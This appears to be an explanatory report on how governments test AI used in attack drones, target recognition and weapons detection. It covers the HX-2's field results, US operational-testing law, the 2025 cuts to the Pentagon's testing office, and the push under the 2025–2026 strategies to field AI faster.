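# Government AI in Drones, Targeting and Weapons Detection: Test Results and Field Performance

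## How governments test AI systems, and what a test score measures

Governments test AI for military and security work in laboratories, on ranges and in service, and the results can differ greatly between these settings. Helsing (2026), a German maker of attack drones, said in a statement that its HX-2 had achieved hit rates at or very near 100% in military tests in Germany, the UK and Kenya. In Ukraine, the HX-2 reached its target in five of 14 deployments, according to internal German defence ministry data reported in *Germany Invests in Killer Drones, but Strikes Miss the Mark in Ukraine* (2026), a POLITICO report reposted by ECCI, a European research centre.

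A buyer can't judge the drone from either figure without knowing which version flew, where, who operated it and what obstacles it faced. Helsing gave no count of flights in its statement, and it objected that the Ukrainian sample was too small to support conclusions. The sample is small, and five successes in 14 flights give a 95% confidence interval of about 13% to 65% for the true success rate. According to the trade publication Defence24, defence officials and the company also argued that the data came from an earlier configuration. Still, even the top of that range is far below 100%, and the ministry attributed most of the losses to technical faults such as unstable video, not to Russian countermeasures.

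Target-recognition software picks out vehicles, launchers or people in imagery. Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, does this for American commands. (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025.) Drones and uncrewed boats use similar software to navigate or to home in on a target. Weapons detectors look for guns and knives, either with sensors at an entrance gate or with software that watches security-camera video. Counter-drone sensors detect small aircraft in radar, radio or camera data. Military staffs have also started to use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) describes how Central Command, the US command for the Middle East, used Anthropic's model Claude through a version of Maven during Operation Epic Fury. Pentagon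 officials counted 378 uses of AI across the department in February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

### Developmental and operational testing

The United States splits testing into two kinds. In developmental testing, engineers check a system against its technical specifications and contract throughout development, starting with single components and ending with production models. The programme office buying the system runs the tests, usually with the maker and a government test centre.

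In operational testing, typical users try to carry out a mission with the system in conditions as close to combat as the testers can arrange. Each service has an operational test agency for this. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (the testing office) in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. It sits above the service agencies and reviews the test plans of programmes on its oversight list.

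On paper, aircraft go through testing in a strict order, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), a chapter on the US Department of the Air Force (DAF). A system that fails developmental testing goes back to its designers, and one that passes moves on to operational testing. If it fails there, it returns to the developmental stage. Once it passes, it is cleared for fielding. Some time later it reaches what the services call initial operating capability, when an ordinary unit can use it effectively. Full capability may take several more years. Autonomous weapons go through two further reviews, one before formal development and one before fielding, under a directive summarised in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025).

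AI fits this order badly because a deployed model needs retraining as conditions change and so keeps going back into development. The summary of the same study, the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), lists the lack of a clear line between the two kinds of test first among the ways AI differs from earlier systems. The committee concluded that procedures that had served the Air Force well for some 70 years fail when testers apply them to AI.

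The Pentagon has since written AI-specific documents for both developmental and operational testing. The guidebook for developmental testers is advisory. Much of the manual for operational testers, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), is binding, and it builds on the general procedures in *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). A separate office, under the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer, issues guidance on how to test AI. Its responsible AI division had filled only three of ten posts by February 2026, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026).

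### From training set to deployment

Suppose an army wants software that spots tanks in pictures from a small drone. A company collects 50,000 pictures and pays people to label each one. It sets aside 10,000 (the Department of Defense gives 10 to 30% as common practice) and trains a model on the other 40,000, repeatedly adjusting millions of internal numbers until the model's answers match the labels. Within the 40,000, it keeps rotating a portion out of training, called the validation set, to check progress and tune settings. Good results at this point show that the training worked but little else, because a model can memorise the pictures it trains on, and the company has chosen its settings to raise the validation score.

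The score on the 10,000 held-out pictures is the first one worth quoting. If the model finds 95% of the tanks in them, it has learned something general about how tanks look in similar pictures. But if all 50,000 pictures come from one summer's flights over two training grounds, the score doesn't measure how well the model finds tanks in snow or under camouflage nets.

The Pentagon wants its operational testers to keep their own independent test set. Under the Department of Defense's manual, this set shares no pictures with the other data sets, the developer never sees it, and it must include examples unlike the training data. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the civilian US measurement agency, is trying something similar with a new platform that will grade models on exclusive data, as Kelley reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026). A withheld set can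 expose a model that does well only on pictures its developer knows. But it covers only the conditions that testers thought of and could get pictures of, and it tests the model as a file on a computer. Engineers may have to compress the model to run it on the drone's small processor, and the compressed version can behave differently from the one tested.

Next the company flies a demonstration for the buyer. This lets witnesses see the camera, model, radio and airframe work together, which tests on stored pictures cannot do. But the company picks the range, day and targets, and flies only a few sorties. A drone with a true hit rate of 74% will score ten out of ten in about one demonstration in twenty, and companies have little reason to publicise less successful demonstrations.

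A user trial is a small-scale operational test. Soldiers with ordinary training fly the drone at night and in rain, against a unit that hides its tanks and jams the radio link. The army learns whether the soldiers can interpret what they see on the screen, how much work the system makes for them, and whether they notice when it is operating outside the conditions it can handle. The Pentagon tells its operational testers to look at all three. But trials are expensive, so they're short, and the opposing unit follows safety rules and doesn't get the months that a real enemy would have to study the drone.

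A model meets real conditions only in deployment, and those conditions change. When the enemy changes its decoys or the fighting moves to different terrain, the model's performance can drop even though the model itself is the same. Engineers call this drift. Performance is also hardest to score in deployment. Testers on a range know where every tank is, but in the field a tank that the model misses may not appear in the records at all. Detecting drift can also require recording equipment that no single mission needs.

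GAO surveyed officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of them at an early stage. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

### What the scores count

Say the testers show the tank classifier 1,000 new pictures, 100 of which contain a tank. It flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 without a tank.

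| Term | Meaning | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate (also "recall") | Share of real targets that the system flags | 90 of 100, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags | 45 of 900, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of the system's alarms that are correct | 90 of 135, or 67% |
| Base rate | How common the target is among everything the system looks at | 100 of 1,000, or 10% |

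Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 94.5% here, but a program that never flags anything would get 90%. The Department of Defense's guidebook gives a more extreme example: a predictor of terrorist attacks that always answers "no" would be useless, yet right 99.99999% of the time.

A detection rate alone doesn't show how well a system works, because it leaves out false alarms. The model gives each picture a confidence score, and someone chooses the cut-off above which it raises an alarm. Lowering the cut-off generally finds more tanks but also produces more false alarms. A security gate that raised an alarm for every visitor would detect every gun. Some developers combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the detection rate) into one number, the F1 score, but it gives both the same weight, which few commanders or school heads would do. Precision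 also falls as targets become rarer, even if the model's two error rates stay the same, so a trial with many targets makes a detector look better than it will in a place with few. These scores also don't show what the model mistook for a target, so two classifiers can have identical scores even if one raises false alarms for rocks and the other for ambulances.

These figures mean little without the operating conditions that affect performance, such as the sensor, angle, weather, terrain, jamming, concealment and the enemy's behaviour. DW's *AI drones made in Germany see duty on Ukraine's front line* (2026) describes a Ukrainian crew that gave up an HX-2 flight under an overcast sky, then hit a truck on its next deployment, in better weather. The trade site Army Recognition reported that US soldiers scored 15 kills with the same drone in an exercise, but said that factors including decoys,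 camouflage and bad weather can still degrade its performance.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained and tested on and the data it processes in use. It occurs, for example, when a classifier trained only on images of tanks in summer fields has to identify a tank in snow. The National Academies committee considered it certain that deployed models would encounter conditions missing from their training data and behave in ways nobody had anticipated. The resulting drop in accuracy varies from case to case.

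### Why a learned system is harder to test

The National Academies committee held that the systems-engineering principles behind earlier weapons apply equally to AI. The Pentagon treats programs that follow human-written rules as ordinary software, even if they seem sophisticated. The new difficulties in testing come from machine learning.

A howitzer's designers can specify its minimum and maximum range, its precision and its rate of fire. Between the extremes its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, so testers can fire at a few ranges and estimate the rest. Where behaviour isn't smooth, as with aircraft and shells near the speed of sound, testers can usually predict this from physics. A learned classifier, by contrast, derives its rules from patterns in its training pictures, and in most cases no theory predicts where those rules will fail. Testers may not even have a full list of requirements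 to test against, since it is hard to imagine a document that specifies "tank" for every angle, paint job and degree of wreckage. The committee regarded the lack of a full list as a fundamental problem.

A slightly different angle or a little noise in an image can change an AI system's answer from "tank" to "no tank", and failures may be scattered among successes instead of concentrated in difficult conditions. When failures are scattered, the standard method of testing at chosen points and interpolating between them makes the system look more predictable than it is and misses its worst behaviour. The Department of Defense advises developmental testers to measure average and worst-case performance separately, and to look for the worst case with adversarial searches, which use the result of each test to choose the next. Failures can also be difficult to repeat because testers may not be able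 to recreate the exact input that caused them.

Retraining can fix a fault in an AI system, which is an advantage over most hardware. A sergeant in the Ukrainian unit told DW that Helsing's earlier drone, the HF-1, also did poorly at first, but has hit more than half of its targets in his sector since the company acted on feedback. However, a retrained model may fail on pictures that the old one got right, and even two training runs on identical data can produce models that behave differently. A test result therefore applies only to the version tested. If the HX-2's five-in-14 result is out of date because the drone has changed, its near-perfect range scores also need to be tied to a specific version. According to ECCI's repost, the ministry documents left it unclear whether Germany would be buying the same drones that flew in Ukraine.

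Language models are especially hard to test because people use them for tasks that nobody trained them to do, so testers can't work from a settled list of tasks. The Pentagon's December 2024 operational-testing manual excluded generative AI (models that produce text, images and the like) until testing procedures matured. Two months later, the Pentagon's developmental-testing office described the testing of such models as still in its infancy. By August 2026, Central Command had used one of these models in a military operation.

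### Three views of how much proof is enough

People who accept all of this can still disagree about what a government should do. Some want independent operational testing before fielding, with the power to hold a system back. Others would field early and test in use, because delay also does harm and real conditions exist only in the field. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth leans this way, and GAO describes the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy as an effort to put speed first. Still others would withhold uses that nobody can yet validate, especially weapons that work with little human control. KJZZ notes that AI researchers and international organisations have long sought strict regulation of such weapons. Evidence could help resolve much of this disagreement. The open questions include how much worse target recognition performs outside its test conditions, whether drones and weapons detectors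 that do well in trials keep working afterwards, and whether human reviewers catch a system's errors. It is also unclear whether testers can keep up with general-purpose models that change every few months, whether a government buyer can rely on the vendor's evidence, and who is accountable when a system fails.

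## The case for independent testing before fielding

The case for independent testing is that the people who make and buy a drone have an interest in its passing. The company that makes an attack drone wants to sell it. The programme office's budget and its officers' careers depend on the purchase, and the general above them may have promised the drone to Congress. Even if all of them are honest, their testing can be too lenient, because they decide which aborted flights to leave out of the score and sincerely expect the next software update to fix whatever went wrong. So someone who gains nothing from the sale should give the drone to ordinary troops, set a capable opponent against them, and report the results before the government buys thousands.

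Senators Jack Reed and Elizabeth Warren defend this view, and Warren takes much of her evidence from GAO. The view doesn't require weapons to be perfect. The *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) from the testing office, DOT&E, describes adequate testing as finding out where a system performs well and where it has faults. Engineers can then fix some of the faults, and commanders can plan around the rest. For example, a platoon leader who knows that her drone's target-recognition software misses tanks under camouflage nets can send a scout to check the tree line. If she doesn't know, she may assume the woods are clear when the software detects nothing.

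### Why Congress created the testing office

In 1983 the Senate voted 91–5 to create the Pentagon's office of operational test and evaluation. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross trace the decision to scandals over how the services tested weapons (Senator Warren's office, 2026). They cite the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that failed tests. Supporters of independent testing want testers to find problems like the rifle's before troops encounter them in combat.

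The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* gives the office's director unusual protection. The President must appoint a civilian, based on fitness alone and with the Senate's consent. The President can dismiss the director but must give both houses of Congress the reasons. The director can give views directly to the Secretary of Defense without anyone's approval, see any Pentagon record the work requires, and send observers to any operational test. The director's staff are independent of the officials who buy weapons. The director may advise on developmental testing but can't take charge of it, so that the office doesn't judge its own work.

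The legal definition of an operational test refers to "typical military users", and testing with them matters a great deal for AI. An engineer who trained a classifier may know that it is less reliable at dusk and automatically discount its alarms then, but a corporal with two days' training won't know to do that.

### What must happen before full-rate production

A new weapon first goes into low-rate initial production, which the U.S. Code defines as making the minimum number needed to supply operational tests, establish a production base and allow an orderly increase in output.

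Before the operational test of a major programme can start, the director must approve the plan and its funding in writing. After the test, the director reports on whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the items "actually tested" are effective and suitable for combat. The same report goes to the Secretary and the defence committees of Congress, and the Secretary may attach comments but can't change it. Under section 4171 of the U.S. Code, the Pentagon may not make its final decision to go beyond low-rate production until the committees have the report.

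Computer modelling, simulation and reviews of design documents can't meet the requirement by themselves; testers must also fire or fly the system. Helsing claimed near-perfect hit rates for the HX-2 without saying how many flights they were based on. That claim would be unlikely to satisfy these rules, because a director could hardly call the testing adequate without knowing how much was done.

Congress also limits the role of contractors. The maker's employees may not be involved in conducting the operational test of a major programme, except to the extent that the Pentagon plans for them to operate, maintain or support the system in combat. A contractor that helped develop the system may not help set the criteria for collecting data or judging performance. The director may not hire advisers who worked on the system, but can waive this ban by finding in writing that there are enough safeguards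 of their impartiality. The Pentagon's inspector general reviews every waiver.

The exception for combat support could be wide for AI. If a drone company's engineers will be retraining its model near the front every few weeks, the rule seems to let them fill the same role at the test. That would be realistic, but it would also give the people with the most to lose from a bad result access to the software while the test is under way.

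The director has no veto over a purchase. The Pentagon must wait for the director's report on a major programme, but it may then buy a weapon that the director has judged ineffective. It may even field the weapon before the report is finished, and the director must then deliver the report as soon as practicable. The director's real powers are to inform Congress and to block a test with an inadequate plan, and the office seldom blocks one. According to DOT&E, the office approved 87 test plans in fiscal 2025 and rejected one test plan and one broader master plan because the programmes lacked the resources to validate their simulations.

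The director's opinion covers only the items tested, but section 4171 contains no rule on when a retrained model must be tested again.

The strict rules also apply only to major programmes, and a cheap drone or software may never cost enough to qualify. The director can still apply the rules by designating a programme as major. The office can also add to its oversight list any programme that provides a critical capability or attracts strong interest from Congress.

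### How often operational tests find faults

Many weapons fall short in operational tests, even though they should already have passed developmental testing. Of the 167 systems whose effectiveness the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, judged in fiscal years 2016 to 2024, it rated 89 (53%) as operationally effective. It rated 77 of 159 (48%) as suitable, a judgement that includes reliability, availability, safety and training. The common problems it lists include immature software, poor network connections and poor performance in some environments, all of which could affect an AI-enabled drone.

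This is the best evidence for the view, but it is not conclusive. The services' own agencies run operational tests, and they might have found the same faults without an independent office above them, because the tests were realistic. A system that falls short of "effective" may also still be useful. The office calls some systems partially effective because they struggle in certain conditions or against certain targets, and a commander might prefer such a weapon to none.

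The office's ratings for effectiveness and suitability were lower in fiscal 2025, when it rated four of 11 systems effective and three of 13 suitable. But 11 systems are too few to establish a decline in effectiveness. If one treats them as a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the effective share runs from about 11% to 69%, which includes the earlier 53%. The office rated six of 12 systems survivable, compared with 30% over the previous nine years.

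The quality of the testing is a more serious worry. The office judged the testing adequate in 16 of 26 evaluations, partially adequate in six and inadequate in four, which is close to its ratings over the previous nine years. Its reasons for the lower ratings included services fielding systems early without operational testing, and testers working on versions that didn't represent what troops would get. In ten of its 28 evaluation reports, the office had too little data from early fielding and early tests for a full assessment. So under the rules that Warren and Reed defend, the Pentagon was already fielding some weapons before there was enough evidence to assess them fully.

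### AI-enabled systems and the test ranges

Independence doesn't help much if the range looks nothing like the war. In DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the annual report, the office sets out a long list of what American ranges lack. Several of the gaps would flatter an AI system:

- Ranges need more jammers, and more kinds of them, to reproduce the crowded and hostile radio conditions of a modern war.
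- They need enough movable mock-ups of enemy air-defence vehicles, with the right shape, coatings and radar reflections, plus the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use.
- Uncrewed systems need safe places to operate in groups, with radio frequencies set aside for them, instruments to record what they do, and stand-ins for other systems that testers keep up to date.

A target-recognition model that has not been tested against decoys on the range will get an inflated score, and even an honest tester would report it. Safety rules and the limits of instruments also make tests less realistic, and the office reports both as recurring problems.

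The office wants the Pentagon to invest in synthetic ranges for autonomous systems. These are simulated battlefields that can run a system's software alone or feed artificial scenes to its actual hardware. They can put a drone through far more combinations of terrain, weather and enemy behaviour than live flights could, which would help with testing a model whose failures are scattered among its successes. But the results are only as reliable as the range's models of the enemy, and America's rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build validated models of them. Testers therefore have to keep checking the simulation against live trials. For major programmes, section 4171 also rules out an assessment based on simulation alone.

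The office is also short of people with the right skills. DOT&E says measuring the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems takes expertise in software integration and data analytics, and it plans to study how recent cuts have affected the Pentagon's whole testing workforce.

Carroll Quade, who signed the report while performing the duties of director, also proposes to change how the office tests by using data from a system's whole life, including the contractor's own tests, developmental testing and early use by troops. He wants industry to build diagnostics into software to reveal faults sooner. This approach would suit frequently retrained models much better than one large test before full-rate production. However, the independent evaluation would then include data from flights that the company planned and scored, and someone in the office would need the time and skill to judge which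 of it to trust.

### The cuts of May 2025

On 27 May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to cut work that Congress had not specifically required. In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), he wrote that an internal review had found that redundant and non-essential functions slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops. His order left the office with 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, and the Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025).

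Reports differ on the size of the staffing cut because they count different things. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 126 civilian posts were authorised before the order and 106 of them were filled. Warren's letter cites the same 126 from GAO's briefing, but the staffing table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 for May 2025.

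| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The 37 posts are probably missing from the table because it covers only units that survived. According to Military Times (2026), the reorganisation abolished two directorates, one for networks, space and missile defence and another for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The table has no row under either name, and their posts could account for most or all of the 37. If so, 126 is the right starting figure for the whole office, and the order removed about three-quarters of its civilian posts. A defence official estimated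 in 2025 that the cut was just over half, which also makes sense because that estimate started from the 94 people then in post, including 12 military staff.

The office has since regained some posts, but unevenly. Cyber assessment is nearly back to its old size, while land warfare has five posts, down from 19. Losing a directorate for emerging technologies probably matters more for AI than any single staffing change in the table.

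In a November 2025 speech quoted by Military Times, Hegseth said, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Acquisition risk is the chance of buying something that works badly, and operational risk is the chance of troops going into combat without what they need. Defenders of the testing office reply that a weapon with an undiscovered fault also increases operational risk. Reed called the cuts "reckless and damaging". A former Trump official quoted by Warren and Norcross doubted that such a small staff could do everything the law requires of the office.

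### What GAO's auditors found

In a review published on 30 June 2026, GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee testing. Action officers, who follow individual weapons, told the auditors that they now had more programmes, programmes in fields they didn't know, or both. Breaking Defense mentions electronic warfare as one of the gaps in expertise, which matters for drones because jamming is among their main hazards.

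The oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. The office removed some programmes because they had finished testing, merged or ended, and others because it decided they no longer needed oversight. The list fell by about a third, but the staff fell by a much larger share. Before the cuts, there were about two programmes for each authorised civilian post. With 173 programmes and 45 posts in January 2026, there were nearly four.

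Other, less visible changes also made the office's work harder. Hegseth's order ended support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. The office's staff lost secure rooms for classified work, and they lost access to the data for about two months. According to Military Times, the office's deputy directors had argued with the services from a rank roughly equal to a two-star general's. The reorganisation abolished those positions and gave the deputies' roles to lower-ranking action officers, though the director told GAO that he was trying to make the roles more senior.

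The largest gap may be the middle tier of acquisition, a fast purchasing pathway for prototyping and fielding that skips many of the usual steps. Action officers told GAO they were concerned that the services could use it to avoid operational and live-fire testing. In February 2026 the office's list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, even though Congress had given it $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to watch more of them. The cuts didn't necessarily cause the low number, since the office's formal mandate doesn't extend to the middle tier as such. GAO has asked Congress to consider whether to extend it.

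GAO's central warning is that weapons may now reach troops with "undocumented operational shortfalls". It identified a higher risk but reported no case of a defective weapon reaching troops. The warning relies heavily on testimony from action officers, who know the work best but had just seen most of their colleagues lose their posts. The lack of a proven case is weak evidence either way, because a year is a short time for faults to surface and testers would have no record of an undocumented shortfall. The office's output in fiscal 2025 also cannot settle whether a smaller staff can cope, because the cuts began eight months into that year.

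### The response in Congress

Congress has backed the office without restoring its old size. PolicyRisk's *§139 Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* gives the current law, including changes from the fiscal 2026 defence act. The Secretary must now request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties, and must fund contracts with research centres that help it plan tests and analyse data. The director also gained access to the services' approved test plans. But Congress added a duty to ensure that operational testing supports the objectives of the acquisition system. A Secretary who has organised that system around speed could use this duty to press for shorter tests.

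Lawmakers also asked the office to report within 60 days on how the reorganisation had affected its work, and by May 2026 it had not done so. In their letter of 12 August, Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts and to produce the analysis behind the $300 million estimate. They also objected that the office's unclassified annual reports had all disappeared from its website by 31 July. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of each report but doesn't mention a website, so the complaint rests on the two lawmakers' reading of what Congress intended. Still, outsiders lose one of the few places where they could compare a vendor's claims with a government test.

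Independent testing can avoid a long wait at the end of development if it starts early. In a separate review in December 2025, GAO urged the Pentagon to involve testers when it plans a purchase, test in repeated short rounds and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of the 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, it had carried out none of them by August 2026.

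## The case for fielding early and testing in use

In June 2025, 79 major American weapons programmes were expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first usable capability. In 2019, just before the Pentagon rewrote its purchasing rules to speed up the process, the average for 82 programmes was 10 years, according to GAO. People who want to field AI early see this delay as itself a danger, because convoys go without the protection of drones that are still being tested.

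Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the argument at length in a November 2025 speech (Rev, *Hegseth at National War College*). He proposed taking more acquisition risk to lower operational risk, and argued that an "85% solution" today helps troops far more than a perfect one that never leaves testing. He cited the MRAP, a mine-resistant truck that an earlier defence secretary, Robert Gates, got to troops quickly by going around the normal process. Hegseth wants the normal process to move at that speed, and thinks purchases that used to take three to eight years could take one.

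GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying "Speed defines victory in the AI era". Outside the Pentagon, an article from the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, endorses Hegseth's trade of one risk for another and criticises the services for continuing to fund systems their operators no longer want. Helsing, a newer defence firm, used part of the same reasoning when it blamed the HX-2's results in Ukraine on an earlier configuration.

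The argument for early fielding is stronger for AI than it was for trucks. Range testing, however long, can't show how a drone copes with a decoy that the enemy hasn't built yet. Faults are also easier to fix. A company can retrain a classifier and send the new version to every drone within weeks, whereas a gun with a bad barrel has to go back to the factory. And some faults are too rare for an affordable trial to catch reliably. If a fault occurs once in 1,000 flights, a trial of 100 flights has only about a 10% chance of revealing it, but troops who fly the drone 3,000 times have a 95% chance of seeing it. On this view, a trial that reveals many failures is useful, and an office that treats every failure as a setback will design trials that are easy to pass.

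The case for fielding early still includes testing. Hegseth called testing "early and often" essential at some stages but objected to "testing for the sake of testing". An Army analysis centre wrote in the U.S. Army's *Department of War Overhauls Acquisition to Speed New Technology to Troops* that the reform "does not call for cutting corners", though whether that holds in practice depends on the rules.

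### The overhaul of November 2025

Hegseth's overhaul consists of three memoranda and a strategy, all of which appear in the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*. It gives most decisions to new portfolio acquisition executives, who each run a group of related weapons and can give up some performance to deliver sooner. Each executive sets up a council that can trade away requirements and waive technical standards not required by statute, according to a law firm's account, Inside Government Contracts' *From DAS to WAS* (2025). Hegseth said the main measure on each portfolio's scorecard would be how long it takes to get weapons to troops.

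The Department of War's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*, in a section headed "Reduce Test Oversight", returns oversight of testing to the services for most programmes and has central overseers concentrate on the most critical ones. "Mature vendors" will certify more of their own work. The Pentagon also promises more ranges, equipment and testers, and plans to consider troops' feedback when deciding whether to renew a contract. In the middle tier, where the testing office already watched few programmes, advisory boards will meet only by exception. A digital system will instead flag programmes with worrying data on cost, schedule or performance.

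The main memorandum's most useful idea for AI is to speed up updates to fielded systems. *Discussion on Hegseth memo* (Hastings, 2026), a briefing for the Aerospace Corporation, says the Pentagon will set up permanent, accredited test pipelines through which these updates can pass quickly. It will also define limits within which an executive can modify a system without recertifying all of it. The briefing gives the memorandum a different title from the published one, so the final wording may differ as well.

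If a new radio has the same plug, power draw and signal as the old one, testers can check those without retesting the rest of the drone. But a retrained classifier can keep the same connections and still classify any image differently, so testers have to run each new model through the full set of conditions. That is feasible only if the pipeline holds enough good test data to run those tests automatically.

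### The January 2026 AI strategy

Two months later, the Department of War (2026) issued an AI strategy under Hegseth's name that contains the plainest official statement of this view: "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment here means how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it. Hegseth gave no estimate of either risk.

He listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. To remove them, he created the Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under Michael's office and can waive any requirement that isn't in statute. In a speech that month, covered in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the Pentagon would now treat such barriers as "operational risks".

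Michael's office sets policy for developmental testing and receives monthly reports on how fast AI projects are moving, and its board can waive testing rules that slow them down. This lets him settle disputes quickly, but also gives him a strong incentive to favour speed.

The strategy also set the 30-day rule, under which Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange a schedule with vendors that lets the Pentagon deploy the latest models within 30 days of their public release. He didn't order every command to adopt every new model, but he made the schedule a primary criterion for buying models, so a vendor that wanted three months for military testing would be at a disadvantage. It is hard to say how much testing of a language model can be done in 30 days.

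Seven "pace-setting projects" were supposed to show that the approach works. In Swarm Forge, elite units and technology companies try out ways of fighting with and against AI. Ender's Foundry builds simulations. Others develop AI agents for planning campaigns or give Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. Each project's intended users were to give a first demonstration within six months, by 9 July 2026.

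The Pentagon missed that deadline and has made no statement about the projects' status, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a defence analysis site. Outsiders can't easily check this single report, because the strategy has the projects show their progress to two senior officials and doesn't mention the public. At least one project already had a product in use. GovCIO Media reports that GenAI.mil, the platform for Pentagon staff, opened in December 2025. If the rest did miss the deadline, that is evidence against rules being the main obstacle, since the board had months to waive them. The War on the Rocks article names shortages of engineers, computing power and usable data, which waivers can't fix.

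### Memorandum 11 and the missing office

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, extended the push for speed to the intelligence agencies. One of its four pillars, adoption, requires agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Another, assurance, requires them to rigorously test the AI they adopt and make sure it is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable".

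A reliable system performs as required under given conditions, but a robust one must maintain that performance in varied circumstances, including some outside its intended conditions. To be robust, a tank classifier trained on images of summer fields would have to work in snow, or at least degrade in a way its users could tolerate. To establish this, testers have to go well beyond the conditions in the vendor's data.

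Trump gave this duty to the whole "national security enterprise", meaning the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and others with a security role, and named no office to carry it out. He gave the defence secretary and the heads of the intelligence community and the National Security Agency 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to draw up a joint assurance strategy and standard test methods. But the memorandum gives nobody the job of running the tests or the power to stop a deployment that fails them. It also provides for an AI test range, if Congress funds it.

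The War on the Rocks article names two offices that could do the job, the Pentagon's responsible AI office and its testing office, but says both have too few staff. That criticism fits the evidence. However, the article wrongly attributes a one-month deployment rule to the memorandum. The memorandum's public text calls only for frontier models to be available "without delay"; the 30-day limit comes from the Pentagon's January strategy.

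### What the Pentagon can waive

The board cannot waive requirements set by statute. The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.02* (2022) likewise bars officials from waiving a statutory requirement unless the statute permits it. For AI, this leaves the strictest duties in place but allows most of the AI-specific ones to be waived.

| Testing duty | Source | Can the board waive it? |
|---|---|---|
| The testing office approves the operational test plan of a major programme | Statute | No |
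| A major programme goes through operational testing, and Congress gets the report, before full-rate production | Statute | No |
| The maker's staff stay out of that test, with some exceptions | Statute | No |
| Operational testers keep a set of test data that the AI developer never sees | Pentagon manual | Yes, on the strategy's wording |
| Senior officials review autonomous weapons before development and before fielding | Pentagon directive | Yes, on the strategy's wording |
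| Developmental testers measure an AI system's worst-case performance | Advisory guidebook | Nothing to waive |

The statutory duties cover only major programmes, so the board can set aside all the testing rules for much of the AI that the strategy is meant to field fastest. Under the 2022 instruction, requests for exceptions went to one of several senior officials, including the testing office's director. The strategy doesn't require the board to ask the director.

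Memorandum 11 is not a statute either, but a Pentagon board presumably can't waive a president's order. However, the memorandum doesn't specify how much testing is enough, which limits the protection it provides.

### When troops can find the faults

Testing in use works if somebody records each failure, the record reaches the developer, and the developer fixes the fault before it does much harm.

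Missed targets are much harder to record than visible failures, such as a drone flying into a ditch, which its crew can capture on video. If the enemy brings in a new camouflage net, the tank classifier that finds 90 of 100 tanks and raises 45 false alarms might find only 60 tanks, with the same number of false alarms. Staff who check every alarm would see the total fall from 135 to 105 and the share of correct alarms fall from 67% to 57%. They would not see that the number of missed tanks had risen from 10 to 40, so a commander could reasonably conclude that there were fewer tanks in the area.

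An army can check for misses by sending a scout or a second sensor over a random sample of the ground that the software marks as clear. These checks take flights away from the fighting, so few units will do them unless ordered to. The January strategy does not order them. It sets up measures of how quickly projects deploy, how much people use them and how they affect missions. People may use software heavily even if it misses a lot, and measuring the effect on missions would reveal those misses only if someone looked for them.

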